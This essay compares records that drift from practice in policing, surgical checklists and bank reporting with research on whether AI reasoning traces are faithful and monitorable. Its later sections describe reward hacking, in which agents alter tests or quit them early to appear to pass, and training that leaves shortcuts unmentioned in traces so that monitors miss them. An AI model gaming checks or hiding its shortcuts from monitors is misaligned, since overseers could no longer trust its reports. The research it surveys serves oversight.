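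Fagan reached the figure of about 6% by assuming that every form was accurate and complete, then counting the stops whose ticked reasons would not amount to reasonable suspicion even if true. A form with only "furtive movements" ticked counted as unjustified, but one that also had "high crime area" ticked did not. An officer could therefore move a stop out of the unjustified group by adding one tick, without doing anything differently on the street, and stops would look better as officers became more practised at filling in the forms. For this reason Scheindlin treated the 6% as a rough minimum. In the 1990s, Fagan's team had done a similar exercise with 15,000 of the older forms, on which officers wrote out their reasons, and found that 15% did not meet the legal test. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the tick boxes may have made bad stops harder to see.

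Each month, every command in the department inspected 25 of its own forms, and a central audit unit checked the inspections. The inspection worksheet had a column for whether the officer had ticked at least one reason. Inspector Mary Cronin, who commanded the audit unit, testified that one tick was enough for the unit's purposes, even if the only reason ticked for a trespass stop was "furtive movements." Officers were also supposed to write the details of each stop in a memo book. Every patrol borough failed the annual audit of those entries ten years in a row, and commanders who received the results did not correct the problem.

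Meanwhile, senior officials questioned commanders about low numbers of stops, and the annual total rose from about 97,000 in 2002 to 686,000 in 2011. An officer could get into trouble for making too few stops, and supervisors might send back an incomplete form, but nobody sent one back because its reasons were uninformative. Reviewers even overlooked some obvious omissions that they weren't used to checking for. The share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

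Two weeks before the trial, the department ordered officers to write out the details of each stop in their memo books and attach a copy to the form. Scheindlin gave the order little weight because it came so late, after ten years of neglect, but it seems to have had more effect than she expected. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo compared the trends before and after the order and found an immediate rise in the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime. Officers told Mummolo that they had taken the order as a sign of closer scrutiny from managers and had become more cautious. The trial and its publicity came at almost the same time, so it is harder to tell what caused the rise. Still, this is good evidence that requiring written reasons can change conduct when the writers expect somebody to read them.

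### Twelve years under a monitor

The court appointed an independent monitor, currently the lawyer Mylan Denerstein, whose team re-examines a sample of stops. In *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, Denerstein (2026) compared the team's verdicts with those of the supervisors, sergeants and lieutenants, who had reviewed the same stops. For the first half of 2025, the team judged 11% of the stops unlawful and the supervisors 1%. Even if every stop the supervisors rejected was unlawful, they caught only one unlawful stop in eleven. By the last quarter of the year, the figures were 9% and 2%, according to Denerstein's August 2026 *Compliance Snapshot*.

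The department's own auditors have improved much more. At first they passed far more stops than the monitor did, but after working with the monitor's team they came much closer to its results, and in the first half of 2025 they found 8% of stops unlawful. So reviewers inside the same organisation can learn to tell lawful stops from unlawful ones. But of 305 stops that the auditors judged unlawful, commands took no action on 97 and imposed formal discipline in only 8. Most of the others led to no more than instruction.

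Officers also leave some stops unreported. The monitor's team looks for these in body-camera video, and in late 2025 it found no report for 7 of the 38 stops it identified, or 18%. The sample is small, but an estimate on the NYPD Monitor website, weighted to represent the whole city, gives the same rate for 2025, or more than 5,500 unreported stops.

In one part of Brooklyn, officers documented stops better after repeat offenders were disciplined, but the discipline didn't last. In December 2024 and again in January 2025, reviewers at headquarters found many undocumented stops there, and local commanders responded mostly with instruction and retraining. Before the third review, in March, the commanders made a sustained effort, and repeat offenders faced discipline or lost their assignments. Reviewers then found missing paperwork in only two encounters, or 1%. By January 2026, headquarters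 had called the same commanders back a fourth time because they had again stopped disciplining repeat offenders.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgical teams' records can gradually stop matching what they do, much as police records can, even though the teams don't have the police's reasons to justify themselves to a court. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a surgical checklist of 19 items in three parts. The team goes through the first part aloud before the anaesthetic, the second before the first cut and the third before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and the count of sponges and needles.

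In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues (2012) had observers watch 142 operations at a children's hospital in the United States. According to the hospital's records, staff completed the pre-incision section of the checklist in every case. The observers saw no team carry out all 13 items, and the average was 4. Teams almost always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, so the checklist still partly reflected what they did, but a reader could not tell from a completed form how many items a team had carried out.

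The gap is sometimes narrower. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an American hospital with a reported completion rate of 97.6%, where audio recordings showed that teams followed the checklist precisely in 73.6% of cases. A review of 26 studies, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but that the share they completed varied widely. They did worst on the last part, which came when the operation was over and people presumably wanted to leave. They completed it less than half the time.

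Levy and colleagues blamed poor implementation and training, not bad faith. A nurse who ticks a box for the whole phase after the team has confirmed the patient's name may well feel that the check is done.

### Whether the checklist saves lives

A pilot's checklist can prompt careful work even when its ticks are poor evidence of it, and the same could be true in surgery. Researchers can test this by counting deaths and complications. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared about 3,700 patients treated beforehand with about 4,000 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11% to 7%. Health authorities around the world soon made the checklist compulsory.

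*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the hospitals adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

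Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. In the eight hospitals, the death rate fell by nearly half. In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as Haynes and colleagues reported.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because teams weren't really using it, even though they recorded it as complete. Ontario hospitals had to publish how often they completed the checklist, and they reported near-perfect figures. But the province had not required the training and local adaptation that went with the checklist in the eight hospitals, and three months is a short time to change how a surgical team talks.

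Sceptics can answer that the earlier trial was weaker. It had no control hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could have lowered the death rate, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Sceptics can also object that people will use "they weren't really using it" to excuse any disappointing result unless someone measured use independently, which nobody in Ontario did on the scale required.

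A study that did record how fully teams completed the checklist gives Leape some support. Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues followed 6,714 patients at five hospitals in 2010 and 2011. The odds of a complication were about 43% lower when the team had completed all three parts, although deaths did not differ. But well-organised teams probably both finish their checklists and have fewer complications, and adjusting for the patients' risks doesn't remove that difference between teams. The checklist probably helps when teams use it as a conversation, but the size of its effect remains uncertain. The near-perfect completion figures can't settle the dispute, because hospitals could have reported them whichever side is right.

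### Banks that cry wolf

The police and the hospitals accepted records that contained too little information. Banks have the opposite problem: they send so many records that each one is less informative. Banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering, and regulators can fine them heavily for failing to report one that turns out to be criminal, but they face no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent one. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how this imbalance leads banks to report too much.

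In his model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and forms an imperfect judgment of how suspicious each one is. The authorities can't investigate everything, so they rely on the bank's reports to choose their targets. They also can't verify how suspicious the bank really was. A stripped-down version of the bank's decision fits on one line. The bank files a report when

p × d × F > c

where p is the probability that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that the authorities would discover an unreported case, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Equivalently, it reports whenever p is greater than c ÷ (d × F). If the fine becomes ten times as heavy, the bank starts reporting transactions that are one-tenth as suspicious.

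All the numbers in the following example are invented. A bank handles 100,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Its analysts can sort them into four groups:

- 100 look very suspicious, and 50 of these are laundering (50%).
- 1,000 look somewhat suspicious, and 30 are laundering (3%).
- 10,000 look slightly odd, and 15 are laundering (0.15%).
- 88,900 look ordinary, and 5 are laundering (about 0.006%).

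A report costs $100 to file, and the authorities would discover one unreported case in ten. With a fine of $10,000, the bank reports anything with a probability above $100 ÷ (0.1 × $10,000), or 10%. Only the first group exceeds that threshold. The table shows what happens as the fine rises. The last column applies if investigators have time for 100 reports and must pick them at random.

| Fine per missed case | Bank reports if probability exceeds | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Share of reports that are true cases | Cases found in 100 investigations |
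|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 80 | 7.3% | about 7 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 11,100 | 95 | 0.9% | about 1 |
| $20 million | 0.005% | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

Each time the fine rises, the bank misses fewer launderers, so a regulator who counts only unreported cases will see steady progress. But investigators find fewer and fewer launderers. At the heaviest fine, the bank reports every transaction, innocent or guilty, and no longer needs analysts to judge which ones to report.

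The result depends on investigators being unable to tell which reports are serious. If the bank honestly marked its 100 most suspicious cases, the other reports would do little harm, because investigators could read the marked ones first. A large store of reports may also help police who already have a suspect and want to search for the name. But a bank that fears fines has a reason to mark a doubtful case as serious, and its staff can learn which phrases make any report look adequate. Takáts compared the model with American experience after 2001, when fines and reports both rose sharply without a matching rise in prosecutions for laundering. That fits the model, although prosecutors' budgets and priorities also affect how many cases they bring.

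The same incentive applies within a single police form. A New York officer faced no penalty for ticking an extra box, but a form with too few ticks could look unjustified, so it made sense to tick "high crime area" whether or not it was informative. In both cases, writers are penalized for what they leave out, so the easiest way to protect themselves is to include more.

Takáts proposes lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. With lower fines, a bank may have so little to lose that it stops looking for launderers at all. A fee lets the regulator keep the fine high while making the bank more selective about what it reports. In the example, with a fine of $1 million, a $9,900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $10,000 and bring the threshold back up to 10%. The bank would again report only its 100 most suspicious transactions, and investigators would find 50 launderers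 instead of one. Another 45 launderers from the larger set of reports would no longer be reported, but this matters only if somebody would eventually have found them there.

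## Whether an AI model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Police officers, nurses and bank staff fill in their records knowing that somebody may check them. A language model writes its reasoning trace while it is still working on the problem, and usually nobody reads it. Sociologists' findings about paperwork therefore may not apply to traces. But researchers can test traces more directly than they can test an officer's memory of a street stop. They can look inside a model while it writes, and they can cut the trace short or change its words to see whether the answer changes.

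### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a checker can tell what the model is doing. Unlike faithfulness, it depends partly on who is checking and what they are looking for.

Suppose the AI agent assigned to repair a billing program immediately decides to change the total that the test expects, then writes a page comparing this with other repairs it never seriously considered. The page is unfaithful, but a monitor that spots the line about changing the expected total will still catch the cheat. If the agent instead works through the rounding honestly in forty pages of arithmetic and makes a mistake on page 31, the trace is faithful, but a monitor that can't follow the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

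In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model (one whose internals anyone can download), to look for security holes in 200 pieces of code. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that went with writing "this code is vulnerable", and cancelled it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they cancelled random patterns. This suggests the written step was probably somewhat connected to the computation, though the result is borderline (p = 0.051).

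A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with human reviewers on 42% of the analyses, and would have scored 53% by answering "correct" every time. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original reviewers much more often than the jury did. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow it. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure the text and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character.

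In the other experiment, the prompt falsely claimed that an expert favoured a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B had correctly answered that Pope Urban II was talking about pilgrimages, but it switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor preferred that option. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had swayed the model, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace was hardly necessary. Most traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the claim's effect inside the model failed, so nobody knows whether the traces describe that effect correctly.

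The two experiments show that evidence that a trace is faithful can't stand in for evidence that it is monitorable, or the reverse, though neither produced a trace that was provably one and not the other. Li, Ma and colleagues imagine a university auditing a tutoring assistant. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers to similar questions, but it shouldn't show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) splits trace monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator, so that developers can find the first one that failed.

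### Hints that the model leaves out

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to faithfulness in 2023 by adding biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with various hints. When a hint changed the answer, between 39.7% and 89.9% of responses acknowledged it, depending on the model. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages depend partly on the scoring method, since three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. In a cruder keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the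 answer would miss most of them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make a trace unfaithful, because any short account of a vast computation has to leave things out. To test this, they generated many traces for each question. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was in hidden metadata or a visual pattern, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the words of a trace that never mentioned it.

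This is a good reason not to call such traces false, but it's less reassuring for a checker, who normally has one trace rather than sixteen and doesn't know there was a hint to look for.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

A model's written reasoning can also leave out that the model has already settled on an answer. Text that still reads as deliberation after that point is called performative reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

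They estimated the model's eventual answer at successive points in the trace, in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had indicated, or that it hadn't indicated one yet.

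The probe and forced answering draw on the model's internal state, while the monitor reads only the text. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer without showing it in the text. This happened often on MMLU, and early in the reasoning. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident in one option from the start, and its confidence did not change.

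Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole trace while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The gains are 0.10 and 0.60, so the performativity rate is the difference, 0.50. If both rise together from 30% to 80%, the rate is zero.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
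|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's figure of 0.417 measures how much faster the text caught up with the model's internal state than that state itself improved, not the share of the text that was for show. It also ignores any constant lead, so the rate would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout. Even so, the difference between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1. It is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose traces were noticeably performative even on hard questions.

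The extra text also contributed little to the answers. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its performance on MMLU with 68% less text.

### Whether "wait, let me check" means anything

Traces often contain moments where the model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. These moments go with real changes in confidence, at least when one compares whole traces. Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. If models wrote them for effect, the two rates would be the same. In one Python question, the model was leaning towards an answer that was right for Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's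 prediction changed at about the same point.

The moment-by-moment link is much weaker. The researchers checked whether these remarks clustered within ten steps of a sharp change in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift. On GPQA-Diamond they weren't, and in GPT-OSS the remarks tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the size of the window. A reader can take an expression of doubt as mild evidence that the model was unsure at some stage (a likelihood ratio of a little over 2), but can't use it to tell when.

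Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, are more sceptical of the rechecking. They cut traces from three smaller models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. Confidence in the answer usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. Yet the text after the jump was full of hedging and verification.

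The researchers conclude that such steps have little or no influence. That may be too strong, because a recheck that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. A better test would insert an error before the jump and check whether the model catches it as it continues. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, the model abandoned its answer in 28% of runs, so it was still using that text to some extent.

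*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), a broader study with a rougher measure, found a similar overall pattern. It followed nine open-weight models through seven sets of problems, recording at each step whether the model's internal activity already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 92% for one model on a set of knowledge questions to 4% for another on a planning task. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised but the model kept producing what looked like reasoning.

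When Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the text of such steps with other text, accuracy didn't change measurably (it fell by 0.002), whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This makes it more likely that the steps were surplus. The 61.9% deserves less weight because the text measure only checked for the correct answer's words, so a trace that listed that answer among the options could count as having reached it. The internal measure also tracked the correct answer even when the model was about to give a wrong one.

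### Detecting an unfaithful trace

All these experiments show how a model behaves over many traces, but an auditor usually has only one and needs to know whether to trust it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for this. Two experts labelled more than a thousand traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, discussing disagreements until they reached consensus.

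Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi used these labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026) to check the standard detection metrics. They scored each metric by how often it would rank an unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simply treating wrong answers as suspicious scored 0.696, better than any purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers. Among traces with wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance.

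One popular metric removes a step from the trace and measures how much the answer's probability changes, on the theory that the answer depends on the trace if the trace is faithful. It scored 0.349, meaning that it usually ranked the pair the wrong way round. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalisation is so closely tied to its answer that removing a step has a larger effect.

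An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, did considerably better. It scored 0.830 on traces with right answers and 0.679 on those with wrong ones. But it read the same text as the experts, and the experts had no access to the models' internals either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the true reasoning path is unobservable, so they had their experts look for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. The judge may therefore have learned what an unfaithful trace looks like to a careful reader. Neither the experts nor the judge would necessarily catch DeepSeek-R1 calmly reviewing four options when it had settled on one. (How well people do at this kind of reading is a separate matter.)

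### When the writing is part of the work

A New York officer fills in the form after the stop, and the stop would have gone the same way without the form. Defenders of traces can reply that a model's trace differs because the model needs the text to reach its answer, so on a hard problem the text can't be mere ceremony.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts this argument in mathematical form. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. In that pass, the model can do a huge number of calculations side by side, but only a limited number one after another before it has to write something down.

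*Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a system can perform between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, the calculated upper limit is 11,662. Each token the model writes allows another pass of up to that length, so a trace of thousands of tokens allows a much longer chain. If a problem needs a longer chain than one pass allows, the model can't solve it without writing intermediate tokens.

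DeepSeek-R1's near-zero performativity on GPQA-Diamond fits this well. So does a finding in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that the probability of the final answer rose as the trace went on in nearly all the models, as expected if the models were using what they wrote. And the altered numbers in the GPT-OSS experiment did the most harm in the first part of the trace, where the model was still working towards its answer.

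The reply fails on easy problems, where the model could have answered without writing anything. Which problems are easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started MMLU questions near chance and reached its answers late in the trace, while the full-sized model often had them from the start. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without a trace. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

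A more serious problem is that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still leave out something that shaped it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had the small model Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' details. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. Then they deleted one detail at a time from the prompt, generated a thousand or more traces with and without it, and calculated

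minimum share influenced = (success rate with the detail − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the detail

Knowing the patient's sex helped the model in at least 19% of its correct answers, and a note that doctors had queried the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, helped in at least 24%. The model almost never used either detail in its written reasoning. These minimums come from comparing its accuracy with and without each detail. To use invented numbers, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then sex must have helped in at least a fifth of the correct answers.

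The patient's sex and the thyroxine note affected the model's answer mostly by changing which considerations appeared in its written reasoning, though the reasoning never mentioned that influence. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding each detail only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. That produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. A doctor's notes could be influenced in the same way, and the doctor might not know.

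Nobody has shown this for dangerous behaviour, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues also suspect that traces become reliable when what a monitor is looking for requires many consecutive steps of thought. If they are right, a trace should be much better at revealing a plan to break into another company's servers than at revealing a bias, because only the plan requires such reasoning.

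### Text that works without making sense

Even when a model relies on its written reasoning, or trace, to reach an answer, the trace may not mean what it appears to mean. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial school-maths problems, for which a program can check every step. All the traces used in training were valid. On problems harder than any in training, up to 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic and grammar but used the wrong quantities, a mistake that readers can easily miss.

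Models trained on traces that belonged to different problems still answered 82% of familiar-sized problems correctly, even though every trace they wrote was about the wrong problem. Their accuracy fell steeply as problems got longer, from nearly 100% on problems with up to four operations to 20% at fifteen, close to what they would have scored by always answering zero. So the content of the traces did matter on long problems, but it didn't have to be entirely correct. Models trained on traces with 10% of the words shuffled never wrote a trace that passed the checker, yet they were about as accurate as normally trained models, even on the hardest problems.

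Across 35 combinations of model and task, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the text tended to match the model's internal state least where writing a trace raised accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42). This pattern may not hold generally, because one planning task accounts for much of it and a rank-based version of the test wasn't significant. On that task, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 98.3% of the answers right, though its text matched its internal state on only a third of the steps.

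The argument also depends on the Transformer design. If a model passes its internal state directly from one step to the next without converting it to words, it can do long reasoning that nobody can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that repeatedly drafts and revises a block of text instead of writing one token after another. Its opaque serial depth could be up to 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model, or only 1.1 times if people can read the intermediate drafts. These figures are upper limits, and the model may use much less of this depth.

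### Why a trace can look ceremonial without an audience

The officer who ticks "furtive movements" has to satisfy a sergeant, but DeepSeek-R1 did not have to satisfy anyone when it reviewed the four options for the third time, so its repetition must have a different explanation.

Boppana and colleagues draw an explanation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed in 1975 that people in conversation normally try to be truthful, relevant, clear and no longer than necessary. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Staying on topic and avoiding false statements usually help a model reach the right answer, so training encourages both. Being brief, or announcing early that the answer is settled, brings little or no reward. The resulting traces are mostly relevant and not blatantly false, but they are far too long and don't show when the model settled on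 its answer. Boppana and colleagues admit that this explains less about cases where a model justifies an answer it took from a hint.

Imitation probably contributes too. Models first learn to write from human text, in which people who weigh options are usually undecided. Afterwards they learn from examples of reasoning, including the padding. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on valid solutions with unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps as well. Nothing in that training rewarded concealment or pleasing a reader. (Developers who grade or penalise traces do introduce such a pressure.)

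Padding can mislead someone reading the trace even though it isn't meant to deceive. A review of four options is evidence that the model considered them carefully only if it writes such reviews less often when the answer is already settled. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote them whether or not the answer was already settled, so they gave users no reason to trust the answer more.

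## What changes when written reasoning is graded, published or penalised

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning trace look good. If developers let the trace affect the reward, even by accident, the model comes under much the same pressure as a police officer whose sergeant reads the form.

### How a reward shapes the text

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a grader, usually a program, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely. This adjustment normally covers everything the model wrote, including the reasoning trace, even when the grader scored only the answer.

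Sometimes the easiest way to score well is a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The billing agent does it when it changes the expected total in the test. Suppose its developer tries to stop this by subtracting points whenever a trace mentions a shortcut. To use invented numbers, say passing the test earns 1 point, an honest repair passes 40% of the time, the shortcut always passes, and mentioning the shortcut loses 0.8 points.

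| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut score lower than honest work, as the developer wanted. But the silent shortcut still scores highest, and even a 500-point penalty wouldn't change that, because a silent shortcut never incurs it. Training therefore makes silent shortcuts more common, even if the model doesn't know that anyone is reading and doesn't intend to hide anything.

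The penalty would work if the model couldn't carry out a shortcut without writing it down. Training can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes, so it would have no silent shortcuts to reinforce, and honest work would become the model's best option. This condition is more plausible for a long, complicated plan than for changing one number in a test.

OpenAI tried such a penalty in a 2025 experiment. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, in which the agent quit the tests early to appear to have passed. A monitor that also read the traces caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another agent's traces during training, it cheated less but didn't stop, and mentions of cheating vanished from its traces, which removed the best evidence of the cheating that remained.

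### Google's accidental penalty

Google ran into the same problem without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They describe a small run that was not part of any production model:

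- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the traces fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model mentioned a smaller share of its shortcuts, and it probably also used fewer incriminating words in the traces that still discussed one. If the 61% fall in the first figure came entirely from fewer openly discussed shortcuts, the model would have cut its shortcuts nearly in half. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, it mentioned 89, so a 61% fall would leave about 35. Open shortcuts made up 63.6% of the total by then, so the total would be about 54. A drop that large is unlikely because the model's solutions looked more like hacking than before.

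If the number of shortcuts instead rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have taken about 46 silently, four times as many as before, and 80 openly, only a tenth fewer. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to telltale features of the solutions, not the number of shortcuts. Still, anyone monitoring the run by searching the traces for suspicious words would have reported excellent progress.

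A trace that mentions no shortcut also became much weaker evidence of honest work. If the model never mentions shortcuts when it works honestly, such a trace was about nine times as likely after honest work as after a shortcut at the start (1 ÷ 0.112), but less than three times as likely by the end (1 ÷ 0.364).

The best evidence that the penalty caused the silence is that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in a comparable run where Google had hidden the traces. It is less clear that the penalty caused any extra shortcuts, since models often take more of them during ordinary training. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because something else, presumably the solutions, revealed them, so these figures would miss any shortcut that left no sign.

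### Reading traces without grading them

Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy against grading traces directly during reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The company still reads traces to detect misbehaviour, but tries to keep what it finds out of the reward.

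OpenAI also tests how well its models can control their traces when asked to. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe these tests as an early warning that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. OpenAI said it would include the results in its system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. The warning comes late, however, if the test is built after a model is released. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control of its traces, but that the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when the model came out.

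Companies have found it hard to stick to these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a new automated system had found that the company accidentally graded traces in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake more than once, which the safety research organisation Redwood Research criticised in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood worried that misleading traces could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models trained on them could partly inherit the habit. It added that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on traces, so preserving them had not been a top priority.

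OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. This is compatible with Google's result, because a trace probably changes more when more of the reward depends on it and for longer. OpenAI expects that enough of this pressure would degrade traces.

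### Silence without any penalty

Even perfect compliance wouldn't guarantee informative traces. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other threats. One is that the same model writes both the trace and the graded answer, so what it learns about one can carry over to the other. A badly designed reward for the answer can also be enough to make traces less informative.

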